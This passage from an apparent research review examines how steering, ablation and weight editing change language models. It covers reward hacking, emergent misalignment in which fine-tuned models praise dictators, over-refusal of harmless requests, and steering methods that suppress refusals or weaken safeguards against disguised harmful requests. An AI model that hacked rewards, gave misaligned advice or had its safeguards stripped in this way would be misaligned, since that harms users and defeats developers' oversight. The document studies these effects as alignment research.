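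Most of that damage was easy to repair. The researchers fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on ordinary text, then tried to restore its knowledge of biology by training on two biology examples. The loss ended up 0.03 above its original level on ordinary text and 0.18 above its original level on biology. The fast recovery suggests that the deletion left most of the model's general knowledge in place but disrupted calculations that relied on the deleted units. Collateral damage measured right after an edit may therefore overstate the permanent loss. In a much smaller model trained on children's stories, Cloud and colleagues found that the damage to other stories grew with the amount of data they routed.

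*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies GRAFT, a version of gradient routing, to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in how its work is scored. The paper reports that GRAFT can fail to remove the hacking. It also notes that an edited model might refuse to hack even when a user asks it to, for instance to test a scoring system. In that case, the edit would also have removed some instruction-following, because both relied on the same parts of the model.

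### Why these agents are a weak test of superposition

The experiments give some support to the idea that goals are separable. Mini and colleagues could weaken one goal while strengthening another, and the Craftax agent could take on two transplanted goals together. But none of these agents had a general slot where an engineer could write any goal. The cheese channels accept locations, and the Craftax weights were specific to particular goals related to things the agent already did. According to the Craftax write-up, this limitation may matter less for language models, which could have learned about almost any goal from their training text.

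The experiments provide much less evidence about superposition, because these networks had little need for it. The maze network used 11 channels to track one piece of cheese, and the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied used 20 to record which of four directions each box would go. A network with room for so many copies probably doesn't need to make features share dimensions. Rare features are also the most likely to share dimensions, and these features weren't rare, since every training maze had cheese in it and every Sokoban level has boxes.

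These agents also had few other abilities for interference to damage. A flattery edit might spoil a language model's knowledge of tide tables, but a maze agent has no comparable unrelated knowledge. Almost its only other skill is navigation, and an edit that ruined navigation would have counted as a failed edit. The maze and Sokoban networks keep separate activations for each part of the board, so an edit at one square doesn't affect the others until later calculations spread its effects.

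If a 32-channel network held hundreds of features at each square, with typical cosines of 0.18 between them, even a modest push would interfere with many of them. The clean edits are therefore better evidence that these networks hold few features than that superposition is harmless.

Craftax comes closest to a fair test because its agent has many skills, some of them largely unrelated. A researcher could transplant the cow-hunting weights and put the only cow behind a stone wall, so the agent has to make a pickaxe to reach it. This would show whether the agent can still use its old skills to pursue the new goal. Repeating the test in networks of different widths trained on the same game would help distinguish interference from shared use.

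## What else changes when a trait is steered or removed in a language model?

Unlike the maze agents, language models have a wide range of unrelated abilities, so an edit can damage far more. Researchers have mostly edited the models' traits, such as flattering users or inventing facts. Nearly all of these edits begin with an estimate of the trait's direction, and errors in that estimate cause some of the collateral damage.

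### Extracting a trait direction

The usual method needs two sets of example texts, one that shows the trait and one that does not. The researcher runs the model on both, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it).

In the weighted-sum model, v is the sum of every feature's direction, each multiplied by the difference in that feature's average strength between the two sets. If only flattery's average strength differs, the other terms are zero and v points exactly along flattery's direction. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) gives the same result for pairs of examples that differ only in the intended concept.

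Real examples are seldom so well matched. Suppose the flattering replies average 2 more units of flattery than the blunt ones, but also 1 more unit of exclamation marks and 1.5 more units of poetry, because people who want praise tend to share poems. If the three directions are at right angles, a push of 10 along v adds 7.4 units of flattery, 3.7 of exclamation marks and 5.6 of poetry.

The unwanted poetry appeared because the edit pushed the poetry feature directly. This would have happened even in a network that gave every feature its own dimension, so neither interference nor shared use explains it. Any measurement of side effects therefore has to allow for a third cause, a contaminated direction, which better examples could fix.

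Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, contaminated some directions on purpose. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and drew about 90% of the examples from a single topic. The resulting vectors had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic's direction, so a push of 10 put about 8.5 into the topic. A combined score for the concept, relevance and fluency fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a two-point scale. When the researchers removed the topic direction from the vectors, the score came back to 0.583. Contamination therefore explains essentially all of that loss. (These figures are for a variant of the method that subtracts the average over many concepts instead of the average of one neutral set.)

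Example sets seem to be contaminated even when no topic has been planted in them. Xenos and colleagues built a filter that keeps the directions along which the target concept's examples vary more than other concepts' examples do. On these sets, the filter beat the plain mean difference on AxBench by 0.36 to 0.47 points, though some of that gain came from tuning the filter separately for each concept.

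A steering vector can be contaminated by something as simple as a preference for one answer. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) considers tasks with two possible answers where the model's mistakes are nearly all on questions with the same correct answer. Subtracting the average activation on failures from the average activation on successes then mostly gives the difference between the two answers. A researcher might think the resulting vector improves reasoning when it only makes the model pick one answer more often.

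### Side effects across nine areas of safety

The widest survey of unintended changes to safety-related behaviour comes from Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*. Their benchmark uses 18 datasets to cover nine perspectives:

- refusal of harmful requests
- explicit bias, such as agreeing with toxic statements about a group
- implicit bias, such as relying on stereotypes to answer a question
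- intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the text the model was given
- extrinsic hallucination, which has no support in that text or in the training data
- social behaviours, such as sycophancy and favouring particular brands
- reasoning
- epistemic integrity, which includes repeating common misconceptions
- normative judgement, which covers everyday morality and political views

Researchers steered three models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) to reduce each kind of bias and each kind of hallucination. In a separate intervention, they suppressed refusals to test how easily someone could break the models' safeguards.

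The benchmark compares five methods. DIM and ACE both ablate a mean-difference direction, but DIM sets the activation's component along that direction to zero, while ACE sets the component to its average for examples without the trait. If the component is normally 5 in neutral text, DIM shifts every neutral input by −5, much like steering, and ACE leaves the average unchanged. CAA adds a mean-difference vector taken from multiple-choice prompts. PCA adds the direction along which the examples vary most, and LAT adds the direction along which the differences between random pairs of examples vary most.

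Siu and colleagues score an edit's effectiveness as the share of the possible improvement it achieves, so going from 60% to 80% counts as one half. They measure side effects, which they call entanglement, by squaring the change on every dataset outside the target, averaging the squares and taking the square root, so gains count as much as losses. With 16 such datasets, a 40-point change on one alone gives an entanglement of 0.1, as does a 10-point change on all of them.

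All five methods had substantial side effects. Social behaviours worsened the most, by up to 76%, while reasoning was largely unaffected. Depending on the model, steering against hallucination shifted political views by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left. Suppressing refusals lowered scores on everyday morality by up to 26%. Reducing bias changed the rate of hallucination in Gemma and Qwen, and in Qwen an edit that reduced implicit bias could make explicit bias worse.

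The political shifts look most like interference. Politics has little to do with making things up, and if training packs unrelated features together arbitrarily, the same edit could shift political answers left in one model and right in another. A feature that both behaviours share should act more consistently across models that learned from similar text. But steered models so often failed to give a valid answer to the political questions that Siu and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two permitted answers instead. They also chose the layer and strength of the edit separately for each model, which could affect the direction of the shift. They make no claim about the mechanism.

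Siu and colleagues also found that two edits with the same target could have different side effects. When they steered Llama against extrinsic hallucination, PCA reduced intrinsic hallucination and CAA increased it. Some of the damage must therefore depend on the direction the researcher estimated or on how they applied it. If it all came from parts that the trait shares with other behaviours, any edit that changed the trait should have done roughly the same damage.

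By default, the benchmark discards any edit that changes the model's next-word predictions too much on ordinary instructions, so these results cover only edits that passed this screen. In an earlier version of the work, removing the screen often more than doubled the side effects. Applying the edit only to prompts that resembled the target behaviour usually gave a better trade-off between effectiveness and side effects. For hallucination, this was generally more effective than the screened edits, with only slightly larger side effects. It did poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions looked so much like ordinary prompts that the edit switched on too often. An edit that is off most of the time does less damage whatever the cause of that damage, so this isn't evidence for interference over other explanations. It does suggest that one of the better ways of limiting damage would normally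 be unavailable for a goal edit, which has to apply everywhere.

The earlier version also allows a rough check on whether larger models, which are usually wider, have smaller side effects. It reports the ratio of effectiveness to side effects for Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. All five methods had a better ratio in the largest model than in the smallest for bias, but a worse one for hallucination. If interference causes the side effects, the ratio should improve with size for both traits, but this is a weak test because the ratio also depends on how well the edit worked on its target.

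### General, control and robustness specificity

An edited model can score well on unrelated tasks even when the edit has seriously damaged behaviours close to the target. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) distinguish three kinds of specificity that an edit should have. General specificity means the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means it keeps behaviours closely related to the target, and robustness specificity means it still keeps those related behaviours when conditions change.

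One of their experiments tried to edit models so that they would answer from a supplied passage even when it contradicted what they had learned in training. For example, a model may have learned that Arkansas won the American college basketball championship in 1994, and keep giving that answer when the passage names Duke. As a control, the researchers asked questions with no passage, which the edited model should still answer from memory. To test robustness, they supplied a passage that was on the right topic but irrelevant, such as one about Kentucky winning in 1996.

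Steering Llama-3.1-8B along a mean-difference direction raised the share of answers that followed an updated passage from 35% to 52%. Accuracy without a passage barely changed, from 49% to 48%, and scores on general knowledge and arithmetic did not fall. But accuracy with an irrelevant passage fell from 46% to 25%. It also fell in all 20 combinations of five steering methods and four models, by 10 to 25 percentage points.

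This is partly because none of the examples taught the model to ignore a passage that didn't answer the question. Some contrasted answers that followed a relevant passage with answers that ignored it, and others had no passage, so that the model would keep using its memory. The edit therefore seems to have made the model rely more on any passage, whether or not it was useful. This looks like shared use, since the same tendency that helps with a good passage hurts with a bad one.

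Goyal and Daumé found a similar pattern when they tried to stop models refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The steered models still refused openly harmful requests in most cases. But on harmful requests disguised to get past the safeguards, Llama-3.1-8B's safety score, which was 0.55 before steering, fell by 0.19 to 0.30, depending on the method.

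A simple threshold could produce this result. Suppose a model refuses whenever its readout for harm exceeds 5. The prop knife request scores 5.2, a disguised harmful request 5.5 and an open one 9. If an edit lowers every readout by 1, the model answers the prop knife request and still refuses the open one, but it also answers the disguised one. The activations in Goyal and Daumé's models fit this account, as the disguised requests lay much closer to harmless ones than the open requests did. An edit can pass a control test because the test cases are far from the threshold, even though it has moved them closer.

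Another method tries to protect proper refusals while removing false ones. It estimates a direction for each and subtracts some of the overlap between them before ablating the false-refusal direction. It did less harm than most of the other methods on some models, but the safety score for disguised requests still fell by 0.09 to 0.25. This is some evidence that overlap between the two directions is not the main problem, although the method removes only part of the overlap and relies on estimates of both directions.

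Few earlier studies would have caught any of this. Of the 12 steering methods and benchmarks Goyal and Daumé reviewed, eight included tests of fluency or general performance, two at least partly tested a related behaviour, and none tested it under changed conditions. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* had already reported in 2024 that steering often degrades performance and that many studies either don't measure the degradation or use methods that understate it.

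### When steering misses the target

An edit can also produce a good overall score without doing what its designers intended. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered models against social stereotypes. Steering suppressed the stereotypes in models that had only been pretrained, as expected, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. The difference was not visible in aggregate scores.

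They hypothesize that fine-tuning makes the activation space more anisotropic, meaning activations spread out along some directions much more than others. This crowding would entangle unrelated behaviours, which we call interference here. If fine-tuning raised the typical cosine between unrelated features from 1/64 to 1/10, a push of 10 would move an unrelated readout by 1 rather than 0.16.

Another possible explanation is that there may have been little left to suppress, because fine-tuning often teaches models to avoid stereotypes. Side effects would then make up most of what the edit did. Raedler and colleagues offer crowding only as a hypothesis. Testing it would require measuring the overlap between unrelated features before and after fine-tuning, and comparing models that produce stereotypes equally often.

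### The cost of a stronger push

Steering strength matters in almost every study that has varied it. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma models, using tests of language quality, general abilities, safety and truthfulness. Side effects generally grew along with the intended effect. Some weak edits slightly improved scores outside the target, and reversing the direction removed or reversed those gains. A purely generic disturbance, like adding noise, should do about the same damage in both directions, so these side effects depended on the vector's direction, as both interference and contamination predict.

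Any activation-steering method that produced more of the intended concept than a well-written prompt also caused more side effects overall. A prompt works through the same network, with the same overlapping features, so if expressing a concept unavoidably disturbed whatever overlaps with it, the prompt should have caused that disturbance too. Much of the extra disturbance from steering must then come from how it produces the concept, perhaps because it pushes features harder than any real text would or pushes some that are unrelated to the concept. However, Yang and colleagues took their 500 concepts from a list of SAE features, and many of these are narrower than a trait like honesty, which might depend on more of the network.

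Steering also did more damage when the prompts weren't in English. On the smaller Gemma model, mean-difference steering raised the score for expressing the concept by 0.31 out of 2, both in English and on average across Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. But it lowered relevance by 0.27 in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency by 0.26 and 0.58. The written prompt lowered relevance by only 0.11 in English and 0.20 in the other languages, and barely affected fluency. An engineer who chose the strength of an edit using English prompts could have underestimated its damage in other languages by about half.

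*Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) extracted mean-difference directions for traits including evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and fine-tuned models on data that strengthened those traits. Steering against a trait after fine-tuning reduced it but also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and stronger steering tended to lower them further. Interference could cause this sort of damage, since history and chemistry questions have no obvious connection with sycophancy. A large push could also cause it by taking the activations outside the range that later layers can handle. The paper also found a way to avoid some of the damage.

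As an alternative to steering after training, Chen and colleagues applied the vector during fine-tuning, pushing the model towards the unwanted trait. Because the vector already supplied the trait that the training data encouraged, fine-tuning did less to build it into the weights. When they removed the vector afterwards, the model showed less of the trait than it would have after ordinary fine-tuning. It also kept more of its general knowledge than a model steered after training.

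One likely reason is that this method steers the model only during training, whereas steering afterwards disturbs the activations on every question, including those about chemistry. The method is more for preventing a change of goal than for editing one, because the developer has to know which trait to guard against before training starts. It wouldn't help with a goal that the network already has.

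### Removing misalignment with one direction

The cleanest removal of a trait comes from work on emergent misalignment. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice, and it also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine. They averaged the model's activations over its misaligned answers and subtracted the average over its aligned ones. When they added the resulting direction to the chat model as it was before fine-tuning, up to 50% of its answers became misaligned.

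Ablation, by contrast, reduced misalignment. In a version of the medical model fine-tuned through only nine small add-ons to the network, removing a single direction cut misaligned answers from 11.25% to 1%. Removing a separately estimated direction at each layer cut them to zero. The researchers then took one direction from this model and ablated it in a second model, which had become misaligned after fine-tuning through 336 larger add-ons on examples that recommended dangerous sports. Misaligned answers fell from 20.2% to 4.5%. The two fine-tuning runs therefore seem to have relied on much the same direction, despite their different examples and add-ons. Since that direction also worked in the original chat model, it may have existed before either run.

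The scoring leaves some doubt about whether the edit had side effects. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. An edit that made the model incoherent would also have lowered the misalignment rate, so the strength of the result depends on how coherent the edited model's answers were. Even coherent answers wouldn't show that other abilities survived, since a model can write clearly after losing much of its knowledge of chemistry. The researchers reported no tests of general knowledge, reasoning or unrelated traits.

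The researchers did look for directions tied to particular subjects, using only answers that mentioned a given subject, such as gender. Steering with the gender direction made all of the model's misaligned answers sexist. These narrower directions had cosines of 0.65 to 0.95 with the general misalignment direction, and the researchers suggest that each may be a mixture of general misalignment and its subject. The poetry problem involved the same kind of contamination, but here it was deliberate and useful.

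Another result makes damage harder to predict from overlap. A single add-on that pushed the activations along one fixed direction caused misalignment, as the mean-difference direction did. The two directions had a cosine of only 0.04 at the same layer, but the changes they produced in later layers had a cosine of 0.42. So two directions can be almost at right angles where an engineer edits them and still feed into some of the same later processing.

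### Why this edit looked cleaner

Ablation may explain some of the difference because, unlike steering, it changes very little on inputs where the misalignment component is close to zero. But two of the methods in Siu and colleagues' benchmark also use ablation, and they still had side effects.

Ordinary interference is unlikely to explain those side effects, because ablating one direction should barely affect a feature with a typical overlap. They could instead come from an unusually large overlap, a component that the two features share, an ablated direction that also captures other features, or the kind of shift in average activations that ACE is meant to avoid.

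How researchers found the direction may matter more. In the misalignment work, the same fine-tuned model produced both the good and the bad answers, so differences in writing style should have been small, and the trait was strong enough to stand out. For some of the hallucination directions in the SteeringSafety benchmark, a different model, GPT-4.1-mini, wrote the wrong answers, so quirks of its style could have ended up in the vector.

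This kind of contamination can sometimes be removed. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*, a 2026 paper, examines vectors that steer various behaviours but also weaken a model's safeguards. It traces the damage to one component of each vector that contributes little to the intended behaviour. Removing that component restored safety and weakened the steering only slightly, whereas the steering should have weakened much more if the target behaviour had depended on it.

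The misalignment was also new. Fine-tuning had only recently made the model rely so heavily on that direction, so other circuits had had little time to become dependent on it. They would have had much more time to become dependent on a goal that developed over the whole of training. The ease of removing a recent trait is therefore limited evidence about how easily an older one could be removed, which is what an alignment engineer would often need to do.

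Finally, the misalignment edit may have had side effects that went undetected. Siu and colleagues' edits left reasoning largely intact and had passed a screen on ordinary instructions, so they too might have seemed free of side effects to someone who checked only the target and the coherence of the answers. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), which measured 67 behaviours, found significant side effects in 33% to 50% of the pairs it tested. At that rate, a check on one other randomly chosen behaviour would find no significant side effect between half and two-thirds of the time.

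The two kinds of evidence would be easier to compare if someone tested the ablated medical and sports models on all 18 datasets. The original chat model is the natural baseline, because a perfect removal would return every score to its level before the bad fine-tuning. Ablating a random direction in the same models would show how much change to expect from removing any direction.

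## What do failed edits to stored facts suggest about editing goals in weights?

Steering and ablation change a model's activations, and their effects end when the researcher stops applying them. To change a goal permanently, an engineer would probably edit the weights. Researchers have rarely tried this with language models' goals, but they have made many thousands of such edits to facts, such as which city a landmark is in. Single edits usually work, but making many edits in a row has often ruined the model, and one proposed explanation is superposition.

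### Rewriting a single fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the standard method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact by adding noise to the subject's name in 1,000 prompts, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". This lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored activations one at a time to see which brought the answer back. Restoring a single vector in a middle layer, at the last word fragment of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the MLPs, the parts of a transformer that process each position in the text separately.

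The second half of an MLP multiplies a vector by a weight matrix W, and Meng and colleagues treat this matrix as a memory. The incoming vector is a key, k, which represents the subject. The output, Wk, is a value that holds what the model knows about the subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, their method (ROME) averages the subject's key over 50 short random contexts, then searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes the matrix so that k returns v:

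W_new = W + δ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k), where δ = v − Wk.

This is a rank-one change, the product of one column and one row of numbers. C is the average of kkᵀ over the keys from a large sample of Wikipedia text, so it records how heavily keys use each direction. Its inverse gives less weight to the heavily used directions, so the edit depends mostly on what is distinctive about the Space Needle.

Any other key k′ now returns

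W_new k′ = Wk′ + pδ, where p = (kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

The other subject's value therefore shifts by pδ, where p is the overlap between the two keys after adjusting for key statistics. If p is 0.1, for example, the value shifts by a tenth of δ, which may be too little to affect any answer.

Leaks build up over many edits. Suppose 1,000 edits make changes of equal size, and each leaks a tenth of its change into the same untouched fact. If the changes point in independent directions, the leaks partly cancel, and the total error is 0.1 × √1,000, or about three times the size of one edit. If the changes all point the same way, the error is 100 times the size of one edit. Even an average cosine of 0.1 between the changes would make it about 32 times.

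### How far do the keys overlap?

In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) add up this leak over a series of edits and conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason long series fail. If all the keys were at right angles after the adjustment, p would be zero for every pair and no edit would leak. Hu and colleagues also argue that the leaks accumulate linearly, but that is true only if the leaks keep pointing in the same direction. ROME also recalculates δ from the current weights before each edit, so in an ideal linear memory, every edit would undo earlier leaks along its own key.

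To measure the overlap, Hu and colleagues took 128 facts that all the models could complete correctly and calculated p for every pair, in every layer of 11 models with up to 13 billion weights. They found some overlap in every layer of every model. The distribution of p was centred on zero with a sharp peak and heavy tails, so most pairs barely overlapped and a few overlapped heavily. Within a family of models, the peak tended to be sharper in larger models, which they interpret as weaker superposition.

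The largest overlaps may have a simpler cause. In the first layer of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, 14 of the 16,256 values of p between different facts were 1.00, and the next largest was 0.13. The 14 values came from seven pairs of facts. Both facts in one pair were about the University of Washington. Other pairs matched Vladimir Mayakovsky with Vladimir Bukovsky, and Windows 8.1 with Mac OS X 10.1.

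Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 probably share a key because both end in "1". Hu and colleagues take the key from the last fragment of the name, and GPT-J's first MLP receives no information from the rest of the name. Editing one in that layer would then change the other through the shared key rather than through interference. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that the facts in these pairs are closely related.

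The peak near zero is also weak evidence about how models arrange their facts. For an edited key k, the average of p² over the text used to calculate C is 1/(kᵀC⁻¹k), and the average of kᵀC⁻¹k over all keys is the number of key dimensions. Llama 3 8B has 14,336 key dimensions, so a typical overlap is about 1/120, however the model stores its facts. At that level, 1,000 independent edits would leave an error about a quarter the size of one edit, and 10,000 would leave an error 0.84 times that size.

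Hu and colleagues measure the sharpness of the peak by its kurtosis, which rises when a few values are far larger than the rest. A handful of identical keys can greatly increase it, so the trend with model size does not necessarily mean that edits to larger models leak less.

A more basic problem is that a key can contain several features. The keys for two Russian poets might both contain features for "Russian" and "poet", so they would overlap even in a network that gave every feature its own dimension. Hu and colleagues treat all overlap between keys as superposition, so they don't distinguish interference from overlap due to shared features.

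The leaks can also be asymmetric. In GPT-2 Small, p was 0.98 from Mayakovsky to Bukovsky but 0.87 from Bukovsky to Mayakovsky, because the formula divides by a quantity that depends only on the edited key.

Hu and colleagues also applied a series of ROME edits to GPT-J. The model's confidence in unrelated facts fell steadily until it forgot them. This confirms that the damage spreads, but the cause could be leaks between keys, damage to something all the facts use, or both.

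### When the whole model fails

Long runs of edits can damage a model's general abilities as well as its other stored facts. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) tested edits to medical knowledge with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can insert many facts at once across several layers. Within 100 sequential edits, Llama models scored zero on both a trivia test and a set of arithmetic word problems, and some of their output was random punctuation.

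Thousands of small, separate side effects would be unlikely to make trivia and arithmetic fail together so soon. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a better explanation in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*. They found that general abilities depend closely on the directions in which a weight matrix stretches its inputs most, and that repeated edits disrupted these directions as the model collapsed. Their method, which protects these directions, preserved much of the models' general ability in runs of up to 20,000 edits. If many abilities use the same few directions, the collapse is more like damage to something they share than interference between unrelated facts.

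### Editing only the unused directions

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known response to the leakage problem. It uses 100,000 facts from Wikipedia to estimate which directions the keys of existing knowledge use, then prevents the edit from acting on those directions.

Suppose keys have two coordinates and existing knowledge uses only the first. To edit a fact with the key (3, 4), AlphaEdit makes a change that depends only on the second coordinate. An existing key such as (5, 0) has a zero there, so its value doesn't change. But if the fact to be edited had the key (3, 0), AlphaEdit could not edit it.

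In real models, hardly any direction is completely unused, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as free if existing keys use it less than a small cut-off. This makes their guarantee approximate, and it covers only keys like those in the sample.

They tested the method on Llama 3 8B with 2,000 edits from CounterFact, a dataset that replaces true facts with false ones. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. Its scores on six general language tasks held up through 3,000 edits, while earlier methods' scores were falling rapidly towards zero by 2,000.

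The edits still had side effects. On questions about subjects closely related to the edited ones, the model preferred the true answer in 67.9% of cases, down from 89.5%. Accuracy did not fall on the control questions in a second dataset, ZsRE, which are about unrelated facts (31.9% before and 32.6% after). Like other damage close to an edit's target, the loss on related subjects could come from shared use or from interference.

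In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed the main results and then continued to 10,000 edits. Llama 3 8B's score fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and from above 0.8 to below 0.1 on yes/no reading questions. After about 5,000 edits, the model also became much worse at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones that sound unsafe.

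AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each MLP before adding it to the residual stream, which may distort the planned change in value.

Some of these figures are hard to interpret. GPT-J's success rate was 99.8% after 2,000 edits, 48.3% after 5,000 and 97.8% after 10,000, and Suresh and Hariharan could not say whether the recovery was real. In their tests, the edited models also generated incoherent text, even when the probability-based scores matched those in the original paper. The researchers could not rule out a fault in the published code.

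### Solving all the edits together

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against blaming superposition alone. When Liu and colleagues edited Llama 3 8B one fact at a time, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 edits. (Fang and colleagues had applied their 2,000 edits in batches of 100, so they changed the weights only 20 times.) But when Liu and colleagues calculated a single weight change for 10,000 edits together, the edits worked and the model kept its general abilities.

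The facts were the same, so the keys should have overlapped about as much in both cases, but the joint calculation compensates for every overlap between edits. It can do this because the 10,000 keys fit into 14,336 dimensions. Overlap therefore causes harm when the editing method ignores it, but long runs of edits are still possible.

Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to how far the weights can drift. A memory with only one weight illustrates the worst case. Every key is 1, and the target for each of 1,000 edits is a further change of 1. An editor that ignores its earlier edits adds 1/2 each time, for a total of 500. One that protects earlier keys but doesn't recalculate the whole solution adds 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on, for a total of about 6.5. Solving for all the edits jointly changes the weight by just under 1.

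In real models, the drift can also compound, because once the weights have grown, the keys and the required changes can grow too, which makes later edits larger. In one run, the weights suddenly grew after about 6,000 edits, just as the model's general abilities and the success of the edits declined sharply.

Edits can also be added one by one in a way that gives the same weights as the joint calculation at every step. As the number of CounterFact edits on Qwen3-8B rose from 1,000 to 10,000, the share of successful edits fell from 98.8% to 91.3%, but MMLU accuracy fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%. On Llama 3 8B, a version based on AlphaEdit scored 20.8 for preserving unrelated answers after 10,000 edits, compared with 21.6 for the best methods that store new facts separately without changing the weights.

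*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) also fits this account. Its method multiplies the weights by an orthogonal matrix instead of adding to them. This rotates the weights without making them larger. The method preserved general abilities that declined under earlier methods.

Editing may damage a model even when its benchmark scores stay good. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) measured how strongly models favoured their own remembered answers over passages that contradicted them. All the test questions were about unedited facts. After 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B through a small trained add-on, its MMLU score was the same to four decimal places. But the strength of its preference for its own answers varied 36% less from fact to fact, so it distinguished less between passages it should believe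 and passages it should not.

The edits also made the model less able to distinguish its reliable answers from its unreliable ones. An error measure for this rose by 0.107, compared with 0.005 after a random weight change of the same size, so the damage depended on the direction of the change. Every edit had trained the model to abandon a remembered answer, and gradient training may have turned this into a general tendency. This is worrying for goal editing because how readily a model abandons an answer is closer to a disposition than to a fact.

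### From facts to goals

The name of a fact's subject usually appears when the model needs the fact, and rarely appears in other text. *EngramEdit* (2026) shows how much it can help to tie edits to specific phrases like these. The method edits vectors that a model looks up for particular short sequences of words, and penalises large changes to the vectors that are looked up often. After 5,000 edits, the model kept more than 96% of its average score on six general tasks. A goal of winning approval has no comparable phrase that appears when the model is pursuing it.

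*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) adapts fact editing to moral judgements by using an action as the key. One of its more than 1,200 edits is meant to make the model complete "Confessing to a mistake demonstrates" with "self-incrimination" instead of "accountability". ROME attaches the change to the end of the action phrase, so each edit targets one judgement, and the benchmark checks that unrelated judgements stay the same. An edit to a general value would have to change judgements of thousands of actions, including many that nobody had listed.

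If a goal is instead a direction that is active in nearly every key, the fact editors' safeguards would hinder an edit to it. Suppose each key has one coordinate for the goal, with an average square of 1 over all text, and one for the current subject, with an average square of 0.01. For the key (1, 1), C⁻¹k is (1, 100), so ROME ties the edit almost entirely to the subject. An input with the same goal but without that subject has the key (1, 0) and receives only 1/101, or about 1%, of the change. The adjustment that keeps a fact edit from affecting other subjects would therefore prevent a goal edit from generalising across them. AlphaEdit would remove the goal coordinate from the edit altogether, because that coordinate is active in nearly all existing keys.

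The engineer could drop the safeguards and attach the change to the goal coordinate, but then nearly every input would receive the full δ. This would be equivalent to steering the layer's output, so the damage would depend on how much δ overlaps with other features and hardly at all on the overlap between keys.

One advantage of a goal edit is that it might need to happen only once. If two keys overlap by 0.1, a single edit to one changes the other's output by a tenth as much, and no later edits add to the error. The Craftax researcher also redirected an agent by transplanting weights once, although the write-up did not test for lost skills. The collapse of models after hundreds or thousands of edits is therefore poor evidence that a single goal edit would fail. But models can recall one fact by several paths, and if a goal also had several, a single edit might leave some of them working.

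The evidence from facts is more relevant if the goal is a large collection of habits, each with its own key. Suppose an engineer edits the habits one at a time with ROME, every habit needs the same change, and every pair of keys has an overlap of 0.1. The first edit gives each unedited habit 10% of the change, the second gives it 10% of what remains, and so on. After 22 edits, a habit that is still unedited has received 90% of the change. Calculating all 22 edits together would still give it 71%, because the joint calculation includes no constraint to keep that habit unchanged.

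An edit that spreads to an untouched habit has usefully generalised if that habit is another form of flattery, but has caused collateral damage if the habit is writing kind letters of condolence. The formula gives the same result whether the keys overlap because of superposition or because they share a feature. An engineer could measure both kinds of spread by editing half of the flattering habits and testing both the other half and the condolence letters.

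## Why can fine-tuning on a narrow task change a model's values?

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that the models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of this misalignment disappeared.

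This effect, called emergent misalignment, is the best-known case of a narrow edit changing a model's values. Superposition is one of several competing explanations.

### A leak between neighbouring features

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, argue that fine-tuning leaks from one feature into its neighbours. Suppose training strengthens the feature for insecure code, whose direction is d_insecure. The activation vector moves by

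Δh ≈ α d_insecure,

where α is the size of the push. The readout of any other feature j then moves by

Δf_j ≈ α (d_j · d_insecure).

This is the same formula as for steering. A toxic feature with a cosine of 0.2 to the insecure-code feature would rise a fifth as much as that feature does, even though none of the training examples were toxic.

The derivation assumes that fine-tuning strengthens one feature without changing any feature's direction, and that the network reads and writes each feature along the same direction. It leaves out how later layers process the change.

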